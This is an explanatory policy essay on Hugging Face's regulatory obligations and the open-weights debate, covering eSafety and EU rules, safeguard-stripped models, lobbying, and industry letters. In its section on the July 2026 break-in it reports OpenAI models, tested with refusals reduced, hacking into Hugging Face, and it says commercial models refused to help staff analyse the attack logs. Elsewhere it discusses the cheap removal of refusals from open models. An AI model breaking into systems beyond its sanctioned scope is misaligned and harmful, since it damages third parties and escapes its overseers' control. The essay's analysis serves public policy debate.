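Australia soon filled part of the legal gap that Gorwa and Veale described in 2024. Its online-safety regulator, eSafety, issued the *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which took effect that December. The standard applies to any "model distribution platform", meaning a service that makes models available as one of its purposes and lets users upload them.

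Such a platform must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. It must also investigate complaints, tell complainants the outcome, and act when it learns that someone has used a model this way. The regulator had planned to impose more duties on model hosts but dropped some after hearing that they were disproportionate and infeasible, according to eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024).

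GitHub, the code-sharing site, argued that it should not count as a model host and said it couldn't detect misuse of models it did not run, according to correspondence published as eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026). eSafety replied that GitHub lets users upload models, and that being "ill-suited" to the job made no difference. Hugging Face could make GitHub's argument about models that users download, but hardly about Spaces, which it runs itself.

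Hugging Face changed its terms in November 2025 after warnings from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The regulator said Australians had downloaded models from sites like Hugging Face and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children. Account holders must now take steps to reduce this risk in the models they upload, and Hugging Face must enforce the requirement when it learns of a breach. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. This is an improvement, because Hugging Face now has a legal reason to act on a rule it could previously enforce at its discretion. But the new term doesn't cover sexual images of adults. Eight months later, Bouchaud and Semenzin found no check on prompts or uploaded pictures in any Space they audited, which suggests that few Space creators had changed their practices.

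The EU's new ban does cover adults. It prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The Council approved the ban on 29 June 2026, and the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). It took effect on 2 December. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Hugging Face has revenue of about $150 million, so its maximum fine would be €35 million, roughly a quarter of a year's revenue.

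*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) raised the concern that a ban on "nudify" apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face that do the same thing. The final law covers more than apps sold for that purpose. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers of other AI systems also need adequate technical safeguards before they put them on the EU market. An image-editing Space with no safeguards looks like a clear candidate for the ban. A downloadable file is a harder case, because the ban applies to AI systems and the AI Act distinguishes a complete system from a model. The re-uploaded Civitai models might therefore fall outside the ban.

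It is also unclear who would be held responsible for a Space, since its author wrote the program, Hugging Face runs it, and a visitor asks for the image. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Hugging Face also has duties under an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires hosts to accept and deal with reports of illegal content but doesn't make them monitor everything users upload. Small companies have fewer obligations, but Hugging Face is well above the limit of €10 million in turnover or assets given in *What are the obligations for service providers?*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán.

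### Safeguard-stripped models

Much less law applies to models with their safeguards removed, which aren't themselves illegal images. By July 2026 the Hub hosted more than 6,500 of these models. One was removed in October, while similar ones remained available.

The main argument for removing them is that altering a model takes some skill and equipment, while downloading a finished copy takes neither. The Hub's search and download counts also help people find the copies that work best. Some of those people would give up if they had to alter a model themselves, just as some visitors to the Spaces that Bouchaud and Semenzin studied would never have set up an image generator at home.

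People who would leave up models stripped of their refusals can reply that the original is usually on the Hub too, so anyone with the skill can strip it again. Stripped models also have legitimate uses. Security researchers, doctors and novelists run into refusals of reasonable requests, and safety researchers need to know what a model can do once its refusals are gone. Removing the copies might only move them to a host with looser rules, as Civitai's ban sent some of its models to Hugging Face.

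The disagreement depends on how many people would misuse a ready-made copy but would neither make one nor find it elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured this. The number probably matters little for a weak model, because removing its refusals exposes only what it learned in training, and much of that can be found with a web search. It matters far more for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Taking down copies of such a model that had their refusals removed would be worthwhile, but it would delay misuse only briefly if the original stayed up.

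## What has it asked governments for, and who accepts its case?

Hugging Face has mainly asked governments to fund open development and not to restrict the publication of weights. US policy has so far matched its position on restrictions, and even Anthropic, the best-known sceptic of powerful open models, says it does not want a ban. Fewer people accept Hugging Face's further claim that openness makes AI safer.

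### Europe: lighter rules, up to a point

In July 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Hugging Face and five other organisations, including GitHub and Creative Commons, published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They accepted that AI needs regulation and that openness alone would not ensure good outcomes, but they worried that volunteers who post a model on a public site might face the same duties as a company selling a product.

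They asked lawmakers to define AI components clearly, exempt people who develop open-source components and share them publicly, and let researchers run limited tests in real-world conditions. They also asked that the new AI Office work with open-source developers, and that the rules for large general-purpose models be proportionate to how people build and use them.

The EU granted part of this request in the final Act. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, providers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some duties unless their models pose systemic risk. The EU therefore accepted that ordinary open models need lighter rules, but not that openness makes the most powerful ones safe enough to exempt.

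It is hard to say how much the joint paper contributed. Its signatories asked lawmakers to build on exemption wording that the European Parliament had already adopted.

### Washington: two submissions, two tones

Early in 2024 the US Commerce Department asked the public whether the government should restrict open weights. Hugging Face replied in March that officials should judge models by their context and use, and that no single measure, such as the computing power used in training, reliably shows what a model can do. It recommended starting with voluntary reporting, funding outside research, and setting similar conditions for models that companies sell widely and those they share widely.

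Hugging Face called non-consensual intimate imagery the "most serious and pressing risk factor" of new models, and compared models built for harassment to malware.

Hugging Face was less reliable about its own record. It told the department that it was "mandating documentation for artifacts over 10,000 downloads", yet Stalnaker and colleagues' data from that July included a model with millions of downloads and a nearly empty card. The company also said it had used digital fingerprints to tell whether two models were the same, so it already had the means to look for the deepfake models that Civitai's users re-uploaded a year later.

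In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them for the time being. Hugging Face had asked for much the same, but so had others, and the inquiry drew 332 comments. Showing that the company influenced the outcome would require more specific evidence, such as an official who changed position after reading its reply. Hugging Face had also criticised the computing threshold in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 for his own reasons.

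Two months after that, Hugging Face (2025) sent the Trump White House its suggestions for an AI Action Plan. The company now stressed American leadership and asked for an expanded National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data. It also wanted public computing power reserved for open-source projects, tax incentives for sharing data, and strong documentation standards. It did not mention intimate imagery, which it had ranked as the most pressing risk a year earlier.

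The company also claimed that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion in value. Its 2024 reply shows that these numbers came from estimates for open-source software in general, so they are weak evidence about the value of open AI models.

The plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open-source and open-weight models and supported the research programme. Again, the White House may not have needed persuading. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, has publicly championed open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

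Less evidence is available on Hugging Face's approach to state laws and its lobbying spending. The company's own list of policy work has 17 entries up to September 2024, all addressed to the US federal government, the EU or the UK. None concerns a state bill, although California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, a prominent bill on the largest models. The list does not cover private meetings or spending, so the company may have lobbied on state bills in other ways.

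### The case that openness is safer

Hugging Face's safety argument, as it appears across these papers and its later statements, has three premises:

1. Outsiders can inspect an open model, so more people find its faults.
2. Defenders can run it on their own machines, without a supplier's permission and without handing over secrets.
3. Many organisations can build on it, so a few companies don't control the technology.

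The 2023 joint paper gives an example of inspection. The Lensa app, which turned people's photographs into glamorous portraits, was producing sexualised images of women. It used the open model Stable Diffusion, and a reporter was able to search the model's training data and find specific images that encouraged this. But this depended on access to the training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't publish.

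The argument about private use is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone volunteering to look for problems, but attackers can also use a model privately.

Spreading power is also valuable, but more as a political good than as a safety measure. It reduces the danger that one company or government abuses its position, but it also gives more people the ability to do harm. Which effect is larger depends on the model. The benefit seems clearly larger for a translation model, and the harm seems clearly larger for a model that could help design a virus.

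### What safety researchers object to

Safety researchers such as Casper and colleagues object that users can strip an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't recall the weights. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee put the computing cost of removing safeguards at a few thousand dollars for a leading model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

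These objections would matter less if open models were years behind the best closed ones, because defenders would have time to prepare. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time. It was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

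In 2024 Hugging Face gave a partial answer, arguing that open weights are riskier than a hosted model only if the attacker needs further training that the hosted service doesn't allow, software can easily recognise harmful output, and the hosted model's safeguards withstand basic tricks. At the time, users could often get around closed models' refusals with prompts, so the company could reasonably say that closing a model added little protection.

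This test is sensible, but it could come to count against open models, because an attacker gains more from having one as closed models get better at refusing dangerous requests.

### The break-in of July 2026

The argument was tested in practice when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their refusals reduced and the usual filters switched off.

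Hugging Face's staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company's systems.

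Accounts differ on whether the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also detected the attack. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using GLM-5.2, and Fortune (2026) also credited the model with detection. According to the company's own disclosure, its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the attack, and the company then used GLM-5.2 to analyze it. The company does not name the monitoring system's model, so it could conceivably also have been GLM-5.2, but nothing in the disclosure suggests this.

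If Perrigo is right, the attack might have gone unnoticed without an open model. It seems much more likely that the disclosure is right, and that the investigation would have been slower without one.

Even on the more modest version, open-source advocates have a point. Hugging Face needed a capable model during an emergency, and the closed ones refused to help. The attack came from a closed laboratory, which shows that keeping weights private does not guarantee control over a model. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, noted the irony that an American company used a Chinese model to deal with an attack by an American one.

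Safety researchers can draw an equally serious lesson from the episode, which showed what a strong model may do with its refusals turned down. Anyone can turn them down on an open-weight model. OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it, which it could not have done if the weights had been published.

AI companies can also help defenders without publishing weights. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller access to its models. Such programmes could meet much of the need if companies joined before an attack. They would be less useful to a small, unvetted firm or one that couldn't send its logs to an outside company. So the break-in is good evidence that defenders should have a capable model ready, but weaker evidence for giving one to everyone.

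In its disclosure, Hugging Face stays close to this narrower conclusion. It advises defenders to prepare a model they can run themselves and adds that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue went further in a statement that OpenAI published, saying that AI safety would be "solved in the open".

A few months later, in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cited public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is the sort of misuse safety researchers had warned about, though it doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed with a closed model.

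### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In the week that OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models. On 24 July, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the government to widen access to computing power and shared training data, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

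The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August. OpenAI had joined, but Anthropic had not. Perrigo reports that Nvidia also led dozens of companies in forming the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. The alliance may matter more than the letter, because if it gives small firms tools that work, the claim about defenders will rest on more than one well-equipped company's experience.

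Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to reduce misuse, since few attackers are legitimate American businesses.

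Amodei instead proposed mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). He doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it could take years.

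Hugging Face and Amodei disagree less than their public quarrel suggests. In 2024 the company also wanted similar conditions for open and closed models, but it preferred to begin with voluntary reports because it thought tests were too immature to base rules on. That objection is somewhat weaker now that British and American government institutes regularly test open models and compare them with closed ones.

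A more lasting difficulty is that the same test would be harder for open models to pass. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters, watch for misuse and suspend users, but the developer of an open model has to change the model itself in a way that further training won't easily undo. This could keep some useful open models off the Hub. The greater burden isn't necessarily unfair, though, because developers of open models can do less to prevent misuse after release.

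Sacks objects to testing on other grounds, saying that a regulator would create long queues and give China an advantage (Fortune, 2026). He compares such a regulator to "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work.

There is a small precedent in China for delaying the release of a model's weights to test it first. In August Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company used the time for tests with vetted security partners, then published the weights under the MIT licence. The delay left little time to fix vulnerable software.

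### Who gains from each position

Companies on both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and six weeks after the letter it agreed to buy Hugging Face. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones, although Amodei denies that this explains his position.

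OpenAI sells closed models and publishes some open ones, so it has interests on both sides. It signed the letter, and within weeks its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

Hugging Face has a particular reason to oppose a ban on Chinese models. These models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year, according to Hugging Face's own data, reported by the state news agency Xinhua in Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Such interests don't make an argument wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the government institutes' test results than to either side's predictions.

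### What the House chairs want

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compare the trend to the spread of cheap Huawei network equipment, which Congress later paid billions to replace. They add that models are harder to find than equipment because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

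They also argue that Chinese models no longer lag safely behind in hacking. An American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. That developer was a competitor, but the US standards agency NIST separately called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking.

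*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations. The chairs would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a record of the components in each AI system, which Hugging Face had recommended in 2024. Developers on Hugging Face's own site name a base model for fewer than a third of models, so compiling these records would take a lot of work.

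The chairs want an American open-weight initiative to compete with the Chinese one, and a bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Hugging Face could welcome much of this.

An American alternative would address the chairs' worries about dependence on China and about hidden behaviour in Chinese models, but it would do much less about hacking. If an American company published a model as capable as Zhipu's, attackers could download it and strip its safeguards just as cheaply.
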